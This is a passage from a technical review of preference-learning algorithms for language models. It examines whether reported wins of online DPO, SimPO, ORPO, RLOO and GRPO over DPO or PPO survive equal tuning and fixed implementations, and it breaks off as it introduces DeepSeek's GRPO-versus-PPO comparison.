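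Unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the online arm's win, because the offline arm was tuned more. The team tried three learning rates, three regularisation settings and two training lengths for the offline arm, but ran the online arm with one fixed configuration. As Dodge and colleagues pointed out, a win is more convincing when the winning arm had the smaller tuning budget. However, the fixed configuration came partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively on Reddit summaries. The team did no such tuning for the other three tasks, and the online arm still did better on them.

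Tang and colleagues then asked whether the online arm won because it saw a wider range of responses. They trained an offline policy on every pair from an online run, with the same labels but in random order. On three of the four tasks, this policy barely improved on ordinary offline training. On the fourth, which used Chatbot Arena data, it got much closer to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did little harm, so the responses need not come from the latest version of the policy.

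Offline training on responses from a finished online policy hardly improved the supervised model either, even though these responses were much better than the original ones. Pairs with at least one response from the supervised model worked better. Similarity to the policy's own current output seems to be what matters. The gap also narrowed as policies got larger, but only slowly, up to 11 billion parameters.

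These results make fresh samples a plausible cause of some of PPO's lead in the Tülu 2 experiments. By the earlier test for unequal effort, any part of the lead that came from fresh samples is due to the algorithm. The size of that part is unknown because the DeepMind experiments used small models and a different loss from PPO's.

### Why a separate reward model could help

Online training may help, even though the preference model learned from the same pairs as the offline policy, because a reward is easier to learn than a policy. In the DeepMind experiments, preference models correctly classified about 70% to 90% of their training pairs, while offline policies of the same size, used as classifiers, peaked at about 70%. But among the offline policies, higher classification accuracy wasn't associated with better responses, so accuracy can't fully explain the benefit of online training.

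*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* gives a theoretical version of this answer. It first assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and considers what happens when a model cannot represent the right solution. RLHF here means training a reward model and then finding the best policy for it, which PPO attempts to do.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
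|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best policy | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| Policy cannot | RLHF is at least as good as DPO | Either can win |

The lower left case favours RLHF because it can learn the true reward first and then look for the best policy within its limits. DPO finds the policy whose implicit reward best fits the preference pairs, which may not be the policy with the highest reward. In an example from the paper, online DPO doesn't close this gap even with a sophisticated sampling scheme. In the upper right case, the reward model is the weaker component, and DPO avoids using it.

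With limited data, a gap can appear even if both models can represent the right solution. Suppose a response has two tokens and its reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features of the first token, plus a simple term for the second. The reward model has to find those $k$ features. A DPO policy has a harder job at the first token, because the probability it should give that token also depends on how good the possible second tokens are and how likely the reference model makes them. This dependence can involve all $d$ features. With $n$ preference pairs, the squared errors in the learned rewards behave like

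$$\text{reward model: }\frac{k\log d}{n}\qquad\qquad\text{DPO: }\frac{d}{n}$$

apart from constant factors. For $d=1000$ and $k=50$, the numerators are about 345 and 1,000, so DPO would need roughly three times as many pairs for the same error.

The theorem doesn't prove an advantage for any reward model that an engineer could train at scale. The first rate requires a search over which $k$ features matter, which quickly becomes infeasible as $d$ grows. The proven rate for a computationally efficient method is $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The proof that DPO can't beat $d/n$ applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and with that much data the efficient method's guarantee is weaker than $d/n$. In a small experiment with GPT-2, using 1,000 to 9,000 training pairs and three seeds, an explicit reward model did learn preferences better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

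The paper also cites earlier experiments as support, but one of them does not fit its theory well. The paper attributes DPO's win over PPO on film reviews to a weak reward model. However, PPO lost there even with the true reward, which could not have happened under perfect optimisation. Because the theory assumes perfect optimisation, it leaves out implementation effort, which is part of every real comparison.

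### Online DPO against GRPO

If fresh samples explain much of PPO's lead over DPO, training DPO on them should shrink that lead. In the mathematics experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO matched GRPO on Math500, which is consistent with this prediction. They ran the same comparison on two more mathematics tests and on general instructions, where a reward model scored the responses.

| Test | Offline DPO | Online DPO | GRPO |
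|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath (accuracy) | 36.4% | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| AMC23 (accuracy) | 28.8% | 32.9% | 33.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate, GPT-4 as judge) | 53.2% | 83.1% | 75.2% |
| Arena-Hard (score, GPT-4o as judge) | 38.2 | 50.4 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO scores lowest on every test. Online DPO and PPO differ by less than one point on the mathematics tests, which could easily be noise. On instruction following, online DPO leads PPO by 7.9 points on one benchmark and trails it by 3.9 on the other. Both differences are larger than the reported sampling error, so the conflict between the benchmarks is real. No consistent gap between DPO and PPO remains once both learn from fresh samples, at least with this 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

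The two methods may not have received equal effort here either. The team published final settings but not the number of trials for each method. They worked a good deal on DPO, finding ways to stop it from diverging and testing several changes to its loss, though none of the loss changes helped. They tried GRPO with groups of 4, 8 and 12 responses, which scored 55.7%, 58.1% and 57.6% on Math500. If they had stopped at groups of 4, online DPO would have appeared to lead by 3 points. Their GRPO also left out the division by the standard deviation.

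The experiment did not include PPO with a critic, so a well-tuned PPO might still beat online DPO. Training length can also determine which method looks better. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) compares online DPO with a version of GRPO on discrete flow models, a different type of generator from the language models discussed here. Online DPO's reward rose faster at first but declined steadily after 700 steps, so a comparison that stopped early would have favoured it.

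## Variants of DPO after equal tuning

Most proposed successors to DPO train on the same stored preference pairs and change only the loss, so any consistent difference from DPO comes from either the loss or implementation effort. This makes them easier to compare with DPO than PPO is. When SimPO, one of the best-known variants, appeared in May 2024, it led DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on a popular chat benchmark. In a later comparison with a wider hyperparameter search for DPO, SimPO led by 0.8 points.

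*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at ICML 2026, reports that later comparison. The team, which had earlier tested a moving reference model for DPO, trained Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with eight losses. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days, so few groups could repeat them.

### The eight losses

Each loss scores the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$. DPO's score is the log-ratio $r=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. SimPO uses $p$, the average log-probability per token. ORPO and ASFT use the log odds $o=\log\big(e^{p}/(1-e^{p})\big)$.

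| Method | Loss | Type |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta r_w-\beta r_l)$ | Pairwise |
| IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) | $\big(r_w-r_l-\frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | Pairwise |
| SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) | $-\log\sigma(\beta p_w-\beta p_l-\gamma)$ | Pairwise |
| ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) | $-\log\sigma(\beta o_w-\beta o_l)$ | Pairwise |
| APO-Zero (Anchored Preference Optimization) | $-\sigma(\beta r_w)+\sigma(\beta r_l)$ | Pointwise |
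| NCA (Noise Contrastive Alignment) | $-\log\sigma(\beta r_w)-\frac12\log\sigma(-\beta r_w)-\frac12\log\sigma(-\beta r_l)$ | Pointwise |
| Cal-DPO (Calibrated DPO) | $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)+\big(r_w-\frac1{2\beta}\big)^2+\big(r_l+\frac1{2\beta}\big)^2$ | Pointwise |
| ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning) | $-\log\sigma(\beta o_w)-\log\sigma(-\beta o_l)$ | Pointwise |

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. A pointwise loss also depends on how high each score is. Suppose $\beta=1$ and the scores are 3 and 1. A loss of DPO's form is 0.13, and one of ASFT's form is 1.36. If both scores fall by 2, to 1 and −1, the pairwise loss stays at 0.13 but the pointwise loss drops to 0.63. Training with the pointwise loss therefore rewards a change that leaves the ranking of the two responses exactly as it was. (Cal-DPO is a mixture, since its first term is pairwise.)

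### Separating the two stages

ORPO and ASFT originally had no separate supervised fine-tuning stage. Their losses included a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred response, $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, so a single run could start from a base model and combine supervised fine-tuning with preference training. They also had no $\beta$, which is equivalent to fixing it at 1. Gorbatovski and colleagues removed the imitation term, started every method from the same kind of supervised model, and added the $\beta$ shown in the table.

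The separation was tested on Llama 3.1 8B, with UltraFeedback as the data for both stages. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with answers GPT-4 Turbo gave earlier, and a statistical correction offsets the judge's preference for long answers.

| Training | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, from the base model | 14.8% | 14.5% |
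| Supervised stage first, imitation term kept | 13.4% | 11.4% |
| Supervised stage first, imitation term removed | 24.1% | 16.4% |

DPO scored 23.4%, so ORPO went from nearly 9 points behind DPO to level with it. The supervised start didn't help by itself, because ORPO did slightly worse with it until the imitation term was removed. Tuning doesn't explain the gain either, since the one-stage versions had 24 configurations (three learning rates, four weights for the ranking term, and one or two passes over the data), while the two-stage versions had three learning rates.

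Whether this counts as fixing an under-tuned baseline is debatable. ORPO's advertised advantage was that it needed only one stage, which a two-stage version gives up. *ORPO* (2024) also uses the one-stage setting to justify the odds ratio, arguing that a plain probability ratio would suppress the rejected response's tokens too strongly in a model that hasn't yet adapted to the task. A separate supervised stage removes that reason. The 24.1% is therefore evidence that ORPO's ranking term works about as well as DPO's, while 14.8% remains the score for ORPO as originally proposed.

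The supervised stage can be small. The team fine-tuned the 8B model on seven fractions of the UltraChat dataset, from 1% to 100%, and then applied every loss. With 10% of the data, or about 21,000 conversations, the final scores were nearly as good as with all of it. None of the losses reached that level when applied directly to the base model.

### What tuning beta was worth

For the main comparison, the team combined at least six values of $\beta$ with, in most cases, four learning rates. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, tuning $\beta$ raised ASFT's win rate against reference summaries by 43.4 points, to 87.2%, compared with 91.2% for DPO. A comparison at $\beta=1$ would have put DPO about 47 points ahead instead of 4. ORPO gained 7.0 points from tuning $\beta$ on the same task. On AlpacaEval 2 with the 8B model, the gains were 8.27 points for ASFT and 3.46 for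 ORPO.

One reason $\beta$ matters so much is that it decides when a pair stops contributing to training. The gradient of DPO's loss is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(r_w-r_l)\big)\,(\nabla r_w-\nabla r_l)$$

With $\beta=1$, the factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ falls from 0.5 to below 0.01 once the scores are 5 apart. With $\beta=0.01$, the scores must be 500 apart. Smaller values of $\beta$ therefore let training continue on pairs that would have almost no effect at a larger value.

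The range searched mattered as well as the number of trials. ASFT's best $\beta$ on the summaries was 0.001, but the lowest of its six standard values was 0.05. The team found the better value only because it extended the search.

### Whether any loss beats DPO

The next table gives the tuned results on general instructions, using UltraChat for the supervised stage and UltraFeedback for the preference pairs. The number of configurations is calculated from the grids that Gorbatovski and colleagues list for the 8B model.

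| Method | Configurations, 8B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Mean of best three, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18 | 11.43 | 26.82 | 26.16 | 19.0 |
| IPO | 18 | 11.24 | 28.18 | 27.07 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | 7 | 10.56 | 27.65 | 26.99 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | 24 | 10.67 | 28.25 | 25.67 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | 28 | 10.36 | 23.15 | 22.52 | 17.3 |
| NCA | 36 | 10.33 | 23.21 | 22.51 | 15.1 |
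| Cal-DPO | 24 | 10.62 | 23.19 | 22.75 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | 24 | 10.63 | 20.82 | 20.26 | 13.5 |

In this study, three variants scored higher than DPO on both benchmarks at 8B, and APO-Zero came first on Reddit summaries with 92.6%. But most of these leads are small. APO-Zero's lead amounts to seven more wins in 500 comparisons. ORPO leads DPO by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, where each score has a standard error of about 0.7 or 0.8. That lead also depends on a single configuration, since the mean of ORPO's best three configurations is below DPO's.

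SimPO's 2.5-point lead on Arena-Hard is harder to dismiss, although the two 95% intervals overlap. The largest gap is in the AlpacaEval 2 win rate without the length correction, where ORPO has 28.6% and DPO 23.7%. Sampling error alone is unlikely to produce this gap, but the correction reduces it to 1.4 points, so most of it probably reflects longer answers.

No variant consistently beats DPO across the tasks. DPO has the best AlpacaEval 2 score at 3B. It also has the highest average accuracy on mathematics problems, with 30.2% on Qwen2.5 7B (IPO has 30.0%) and 32.8% on the 14B model, where ORPO is practically level.

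The searches were not completely equal. At 8B, SimPO was tried with only one learning rate, while DPO and IPO were tried with three because their scores had been falling as the rate went down. More work also went into tuning SimPO than its seven runs, because the team took its learning rate and $\gamma$-to-$\beta$ ratio from SimPO's developers, who had used the same datasets.

The AlpacaEval 2 scores also reflect some luck, because the team used that benchmark both to choose configurations and to report results. This would tend to favour methods with more trials, which were mostly the pointwise ones.

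### Pairwise against pointwise losses

The clearest difference that remains after equal tuning is between pairwise and pointwise losses. At 8B, the four pairwise losses average 27.7% on AlpacaEval 2, and the four pointwise losses average 22.6%. The pairwise group had 67 configurations in total and the pointwise group had 112, so a larger tuning budget can't explain the pairwise group's higher average.

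Gorbatovski and colleagues checked it with a permutation test. If the label "pairwise" had nothing to do with the scores, any four of the eight methods could equally well have carried it. There are

$$\binom84=70$$

ways to choose them. The test computes the difference between the two group means for each choice and counts how many are at least as large as the real one. At 8B the real grouping gives the largest difference of all, so $p=1/70=0.014$.

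With eight methods, $p=0.014$ is the lowest possible value, and it means that all four pairwise scores were higher than all four pointwise scores. It doesn't measure how far apart the two groups are, because a larger gap would not lower it further.

| Measure | Pairwise lead, 3B | $p$, 3B | Pairwise lead, 8B | $p$, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.49 | 0.057 | 5.13 | 0.014 |
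| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 1.51 | 0.014 | 7.36 | 0.014 |
| Arena-Hard | 1.40 | 0.014 | 4.85 | 0.014 |
| MT-Bench (scale of 1 to 10) | 0.01 | 0.443 | 0.25 | 0.014 |

At 3B the results are mixed. Two measures reach the minimum value, length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold, and MT-Bench shows essentially no gap. The four results at 8B come from the same eight trained models, so they are not independent confirmations. The test also treats the methods as interchangeable, which doesn't account for the possibility that related losses may score alike.

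Using the same score in both kinds of loss gives better evidence. ORPO and ASFT both use the log odds, and ORPO beat ASFT by 7.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 with 8B models. The team also tried two other scores in both kinds of loss on the mathematics problems. One was AlphaPO's score, which generalises SimPO's, and the other was the forward-KL score, which depends on $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ without a logarithm.

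| Score used in both losses | Pairwise lead, Qwen2.5 7B | Pairwise lead, Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Log odds (ORPO minus ASFT) | 0.63 | 1.99 |
| AlphaPO | 0.23 | 2.35 |
| Forward-KL | 0.30 | 0.89 |

The pairwise version outperformed the pointwise version in every comparison, by a wider margin on the larger model. The score still matters. The pairwise forward-KL loss reached only 28.4% at 14B, below all four pointwise losses in the main comparison, though it was also tuned with a smaller search.

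The range of learning rates may have been too narrow. At 8B, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest rate tried, 0.0000003, and DPO and IPO did best at the highest, 0.000001, so all five might have done better at rates outside the range.

### Why pairwise losses might be better

The two kinds of loss start out almost the same. For a pointwise loss of ASFT's form with score $r$, the gradient is

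$$-\beta\big[\sigma(-\beta r_w)\nabla r_w-\sigma(\beta r_l)\nabla r_l\big]$$

When $\beta$ is close to zero, every $\sigma(\cdot)$ here and in DPO's gradient is close to one half. Both gradients are then approximately $-\frac{\beta}{2}(\nabla r_w-\nabla r_l)$, so the two losses move the model in the same direction. The gradients diverge once the scores have grown large enough that $\beta r$ is no longer close to zero.

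The team's explanation is that prompts differ in the overall level of their scores. A pairwise loss is unaffected by that level, but a pointwise loss trains the model to correct for it, which uses capacity the model could have used for ranking. In an artificial problem, they trained tiny networks to rank two responses per prompt and added the same bonus to both responses on half the prompts. All the losses were equally accurate without the bonus, but pairwise losses did better with it in networks with three hidden units. With one hidden unit the results overlapped, and with more than four the gap disappeared.

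This agrees with the summary on the conference page for *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, which describes the advantage as strongest for tasks of medium difficulty. But the explanation allows for a gap on medium tasks and none on easy or hard ones, and the team decided which tasks were easy, medium or hard after seeing the results. The explanation would be more convincing if it predicted where the gap would appear for a new model. All these results also concern fixed preference pairs, and fresh samples could change them.

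### The role of model judges

Language models rated the responses in UltraFeedback and also judged AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, so a loss could score well by matching the models' preferences even if people disagreed. Two of the team's checks reduce this worry. On MT-Bench, with Kimi K2.5 as judge, the two groups' scores did not overlap at 8B. On the mathematics tests, which need no judge, all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones at 14B. The team calls the groups comparable at 7B, though the same permutation test on the average accuracies gives a p-value of $3/70$, or about 0.043.

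The order among the pairwise losses is less certain. ORPO ranks first on AlpacaEval 2 at 8B, SimPO on Arena-Hard and DPO on mathematics, so a paper that reported only one of these benchmarks could have named any of the three losses the best, depending on which benchmark it chose.

### How SimPO's developers tuned DPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, warned that earlier work may have underestimated the importance of tuning and so produced weak baselines. They tuned every method, trying the same four learning rates for each. For the Llama 3 model they fine-tuned themselves, they chose the sampling temperature using DPO and used it for all the other methods, which if anything favoured DPO.

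The search over the remaining settings was larger for SimPO than for DPO. It covered three values of $\beta$ for DPO, making 12 configurations, and two values of $\beta$ and six of the margin $\gamma$ for SimPO, making 48. If the two methods had been equally good, SimPO would still have won 80% of the time just because it had more trials.

But the paper's other baselines suggest that this was not the main reason for SimPO's lead. R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to DPO, also had 48 configurations, but it scored only 0.8 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 on average. SimPO beat R-DPO by 3.6 to 4.8 points. SLiC-HF, another preference loss, had 64 configurations and did worse than DPO in all four of the paper's settings.

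The range of $\beta$ may have done more harm. Meng and colleagues tried nothing below 0.01 for DPO, and their own results on one Mistral model suggested that smaller values helped. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that 0.003 worked best on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 on Mistral 7B. For IPO, the best value on both models was 0.001, a tenth of the lowest that Meng and colleagues tried.

The two studies' setups are most similar for the 8B Llama model, with UltraChat for supervised fine-tuning and UltraFeedback for the preference pairs. The table shows each variant's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

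| Method | Llama 3 8B, DPO's beta from 0.01 to 0.1 | Llama 3.1 8B, DPO's beta from 0.001 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | +3.8 | +0.8 |
| IPO | −3.8 | +1.4 |
| ORPO | −6.0 | +1.4 |

SimPO is nearly 10 points ahead of ORPO in the first column, but the four pairwise methods are within 1.5 points of each other in the second. Some of the change comes from ORPO's loss. Meng and colleagues started ORPO from a supervised model but kept the imitation term, a combination that scored only 13.4% in the stage experiment. The studies also used different versions of Llama and different learning rates for the supervised stage, so the wider grids can't be the only cause of the change.

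SimPO's margin is a real part of the algorithm, and it accounted for much of the reported lead over DPO on one model. Removing the margin ($\gamma=0$) cut that lead from 6.4 points to 1.7 on the Mistral model that the SimPO team had fine-tuned itself, but only from 5.3 to 4.1 on an instruction-tuned Mistral model. The preference pairs for the instruction-tuned model came from its own responses. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not repeat that setting, so SimPO may still have an advantage there over a fully tuned DPO.

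## REINFORCE and RLOO against PPO with learned reward models

PPO has many parts, which gives a team more ways to get it wrong. In February 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues argued that RLHF doesn't need most of those parts. Their RLOO models, trained without a critic, beat their PPO models by 10 to 32 points. A month later, another team released a PPO model of the same size that came within half a point of RLOO on one of the tasks. Dropping the critic saves memory, but the evidence that it produces a better model is weak.

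### The case against PPO's parts

In most reinforcement learning, the policy starts random, and one large, noisy update can ruin it. PPO's critic and clip guard against this. A language model starts RLHF after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so Ahmadian and colleagues expected its updates to be much less noisy. They found that a supervised fine-tuned Llama model already concentrated its probability on a few of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. At each step after the first, the most probable token had about 60% of the probability, and the top 16 together had more than 90%.

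This doesn't quite show that the noise is small. Even a 60-token response made up of the most likely token at every step would have a probability of at most about 5 in 100 trillion. Two samples for the same prompt will therefore almost never match, and their rewards may be far apart.

The team's ablations are more direct evidence. The team trained PPO on the Anthropic dialogue data with $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward fell with each decrease in $\lambda$. Lower values rely more on the critic's predictions, and even at $\lambda=0.95$ the final reward has a weight of only $0.95^{59}\approx0.05$ at the first token of a 60-token response. The team concluded that RLHF has too little noise to justify the bias that a critic introduces.

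But that bias comes from errors in the critic. If its predictions were exact, $\lambda=0$ would give every token the correct advantage, with no noise. The ablation therefore shows that this critic was not accurate enough to rely on. The paper doesn't state how the team initialised the critic, and one copied from the reward model might have done better.

Turning off the clip made almost no difference, and if anything helped slightly. The clip had affected less than 5% of the loss in an average batch. The team took only two gradient steps per batch, so the policy had little chance to move far from the policy that generated the responses. A team that reuses each batch for many more steps might still need the clip.

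### Where the points come from

The main experiments used Pythia 6.9B on Reddit summaries and on dialogue, and Llama 7B on dialogue only. For 1,000 test prompts, GPT-4 compared each model's response with the reference summary or the preferred response in the dataset, and the table shows the win rates.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
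| RLOO, two samples per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

Vanilla policy gradient keeps PPO's critic but sets $\lambda=1$ and removes the clip and the probability ratio. REINFORCE also removes the critic, and RLOO then adds more samples per prompt. Comparing each method with the next divides RLOO's lead over PPO into three parts.

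| Change | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set $\lambda=1$, remove the clip and the ratio | +2.8 | +7.2 | +20.3 |
| Remove the critic, treat the response as one action | +0.3 | +1.5 | +3.0 |
| Compare four samples for the same prompt | +7.2 | +5.8 | +8.8 |
| RLOO's total lead over PPO | +10.3 | +14.5 | +32.1 |

Removing the critic raises the win rate by at most 3 points, which could be noise because the standard error of a difference between two of these win rates is about 2 points. The critic seems to add nothing once $\lambda$ is 1, which is a good reason to remove it and save memory, but there is little sign that it does harm.

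On Llama dialogue, 63% of the lead comes from the first row. An engineer can set $\lambda=1$ in ordinary PPO and disable the clip with a very large $\varepsilon$, so most of this gap looks like a tuning difference. Ahmadian and colleagues don't give the value of $\lambda$ in their main PPO runs. If it was already 1, the 20 points would have to come from the clip and the ratio, which hardly mattered in their ablation, so either $\lambda$ was lower or something else went wrong.

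The response lengths also suggest a problem. PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens on this task, compared with 39.1 for vanilla policy gradient and 60.6 for RLOO with four samples. Asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model answered in one nine-word sentence. GPT-4 picked the more helpful response, so answers this short were likely to lose.

PPO's score is also 30 points below DPO's here. On the same dialogue data, Xu and colleagues' unmodified library version of PPO beat DPO, and Ivison and colleagues found that the two performed almost equally. Those teams used other models and measures, but those differences are unlikely to explain a 30-point gap.

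### Samples, compute and search

PPO and RLOO got nearly the same number of tuning trials. The team tried learning rates of 0.000001 and 0.00001 for both methods, and also 0.00002 for RLOO. They chose 0.000001 for everything, so the extra trial gave RLOO no advantage. Both methods also had the same KL coefficient on each task and the same number of gradient steps per batch, and the team always tested the checkpoint with the highest test reward.

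The same number of trials covered PPO's search space less thoroughly, because PPO has settings that RLOO lacks. The team did search over $\lambda$ and found that 1 worked best, but they reported the version with $\lambda=1$ as a separate algorithm, vanilla policy gradient, rather than as a better-tuned PPO. This labeling adds 20 points to RLOO's reported lead over PPO on Llama dialogue.

The methods probably used different numbers of samples per prompt. The paper doesn't give PPO's number, but one is the usual choice. The third row of the table therefore combines a better reward baseline with what may be four times as much data. More samples didn't always help, though, since two per prompt beat four by 3.9 points on Pythia dialogue.

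The team didn't match compute either. RLOO spends more on generating responses, and PPO spends more on training a second model.

### A stronger PPO on the same summaries

*REBEL* (2024), which introduces another reinforcement learning method, lists published results for Pythia 6.9B on Reddit summaries. It gives 77.9% for RLOO with four samples, taken from Ahmadian and colleagues, and 77.6% for PPO, taken from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. Using this PPO result reduces RLOO's lead from 10.3 points to 0.3.

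The two results come from different teams, each with its own supervised models, reward models and evaluations. For example, GPT-3.5 was the judge for the results in the PPO team's main plot. The 0.3 figure is therefore imprecise, but these differences in setup would have to account for about 10 points to restore RLOO's original lead.

The stronger PPO used a learning rate of 0.000003 for every stage of training, with no search over other values, and was run with four seeds. Measured by number of trials, it was tuned less than the weaker PPO. The effort went into implementation details instead, such as disabling dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same token gets a different probability each time the code computes it, so $\rho_t$ isn't 1 before the first gradient step and the KL penalty is unreliable.

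Another detail was which token's reward to use. The reward model outputs a number at every token, but only the one at the end-of-text token is meaningful. In one example from the paper, that number is 0.65, while the number two tokens earlier is −1.83. Using the wrong token would train the policy on a very different reward, whichever algorithm was used.

RLOO benefited from this work too. Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) describes an RLOO implementation built on the same PPO code, with the same supervised and reward models. With two samples per prompt, its 6.9B model had a win rate of 78.7%, compared with 74.2% for the original two-sample version. Better code may thus have raised RLOO's win rate by about 4.5 points and PPO's by about 10. Hugging Face claims only that RLOO's win rate is competitive with PPO's.

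RLOO shows no lead in two smaller runs either. Both runs used the same 1-billion-parameter supervised model as a starting point and the same reward model. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation reports that PPO raised the win rate from 33.0% to 64.7%, and its *RLOO Trainer* documentation reports that RLOO raised it from 34.4% to 53.2%. But the runs had different judges (GPT-4o mini for PPO and GPT-3.5 for RLOO) and different batch settings, so we can't use these win rates to rank the algorithms.

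### What dropping the critic saves

PPO holds four models in memory and trains two of them, the policy and the critic. RLOO has no critic, so it holds three models and trains one. With common settings, a model in training needs about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimiser state, while a frozen model needs 2. PPO then needs $2\times16+2\times2=36$ bytes per parameter and RLOO needs 20, a saving of 44%. For models with 6.9 billion parameters, this is 248 GB against 138 GB, before counting the intermediate results that training also stores.

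Hugging Face measured a larger memory saving, of 50% to 70%. A critic the same size as the policy should account for at most half of PPO's memory, so savings near 70% probably also come from other differences between the two programs.

RLOO also ran twice as fast as PPO with 1B models and up to three times as fast with 6.9B models. This advantage depends heavily on the setup. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time, so cutting the critic's updates could have saved at most 5%. But memory use can affect speed indirectly. The stronger PPO fit in memory only after two of its four 6.9B models were offloaded to the CPU, which usually slows training. RLOO needs offloading less often, and the freed memory also allows larger batches.

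The number of samples per prompt also affects how much time and memory RLOO needs. *REBEL* reports time and peak memory for 2.8B models on batches of 512 prompts. RLOO with two samples per prompt needed about as much of both as the paper's own method. PPO and RLOO with four samples were both slower and used more memory.

### REINFORCE++

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a later critic-free method that goes back to one response per prompt. It takes the reward minus the KL penalty as each token's advantage, then normalises the advantages across the batch. This normalisation is the core of the new algorithm, although Xu and colleagues added the same step to PPO as an improvement to the existing one.

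For the test with a learned reward, Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts, using a reward model trained on about 700,000 preference pairs.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Arena-Hard score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| ReMax | 2 | 45.1 | 805 |
| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |

ReMax subtracts the reward of the response the model gives by always picking the most probable token. REINFORCE++ did about as well as the others while using the fewest samples. Its 2.1-point lead over RLOO is small for a benchmark with 500 prompts. This result is good evidence that general chat training doesn't need four samples per prompt, but it isn't evidence about PPO, which the team included only in a test on mathematics with checkable answers.

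### Better suited or easier to get right

These results allow two explanations for RLOO's original lead. One is that simpler methods suit RLHF better, because the policy starts out strong and the reward arrives only at the end of each response. The other is that PPO can do equally well but is more often badly tuned or implemented with a bug.

If simpler methods are better suited to RLHF, their lead should survive improvements to PPO, but if they are only easier to get right, it should shrink. On Reddit summaries, it shrank almost to nothing. RLOO's lead on dialogue has not been tested this way, because none of the later runs trained both methods on that data. The short responses and the poor result against DPO still make a faulty PPO baseline the likelier explanation for that lead.

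Other accounts also point towards ease of use. In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, Lambert reported that prominent colleagues considered the open-source tools for large-scale RLHF largely broken. His book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that many of these algorithms can be tuned to fit a particular task. Ahmadian and colleagues show that RLOO tolerates a noisy reward and a high KL coefficient, but they compared it with RAFT, a method that fine-tunes on the best of several sampled responses, so their result doesn't show that PPO tolerates these conditions less well.

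RLOO also has implementation pitfalls. In Hugging Face's code, rounding in a 16-bit number format made token probabilities differ slightly between generation and training. PPO clips the ratio of these probabilities separately for each token, and it lost the gradient for about 3% of its data. RLOO clipped the ratio for the whole response, so the errors of all the tokens multiplied. With independent errors of about 5% per token, the ratio for a 50-token summary would fall outside the limits of 0.8 and 1.2 about 57% of the time. Clipping removes the gradient in roughly half of those cases, or 28% of the data. The observed loss was 20% to 40%, yet RLOO's win rates were good enough that nobody would have suspected a problem from them.

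The strongest argument for critic-free methods is therefore that they need fewer resources. A team that can match PPO's quality with roughly half the memory has a good reason to switch, even if the reported gap in quality was never real. Showing a difference in quality would require training PPO and RLOO with the same learned reward model, the same number of sampled responses and a matched hyperparameter search that includes $\lambda$ and the critic. None of these studies did that, including REINFORCE++, the only one from 2025 or later.

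## GRPO against PPO on mathematical reasoning

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so training needs no learned reward model. GRPO became the best-known algorithm for this kind of training after DeepSeek used it for its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek also compared GRPO with PPO, and the result depended almost entirely on PPO's GAE $\lambda$. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the usual value of 0.95 but nearly matched it at $\lambda=1$.

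### DeepSeek's comparison

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the Nature version of DeepSeek's R1 paper, compares GRPO with PPO in its supplement. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which has 16 billion parameters and uses 2.4 billion per token, on MATH, a collection of competition problems. It ran PPO with $\lambda=0.95$, the default in most open-source PPO code, and with $\lambda=1$.

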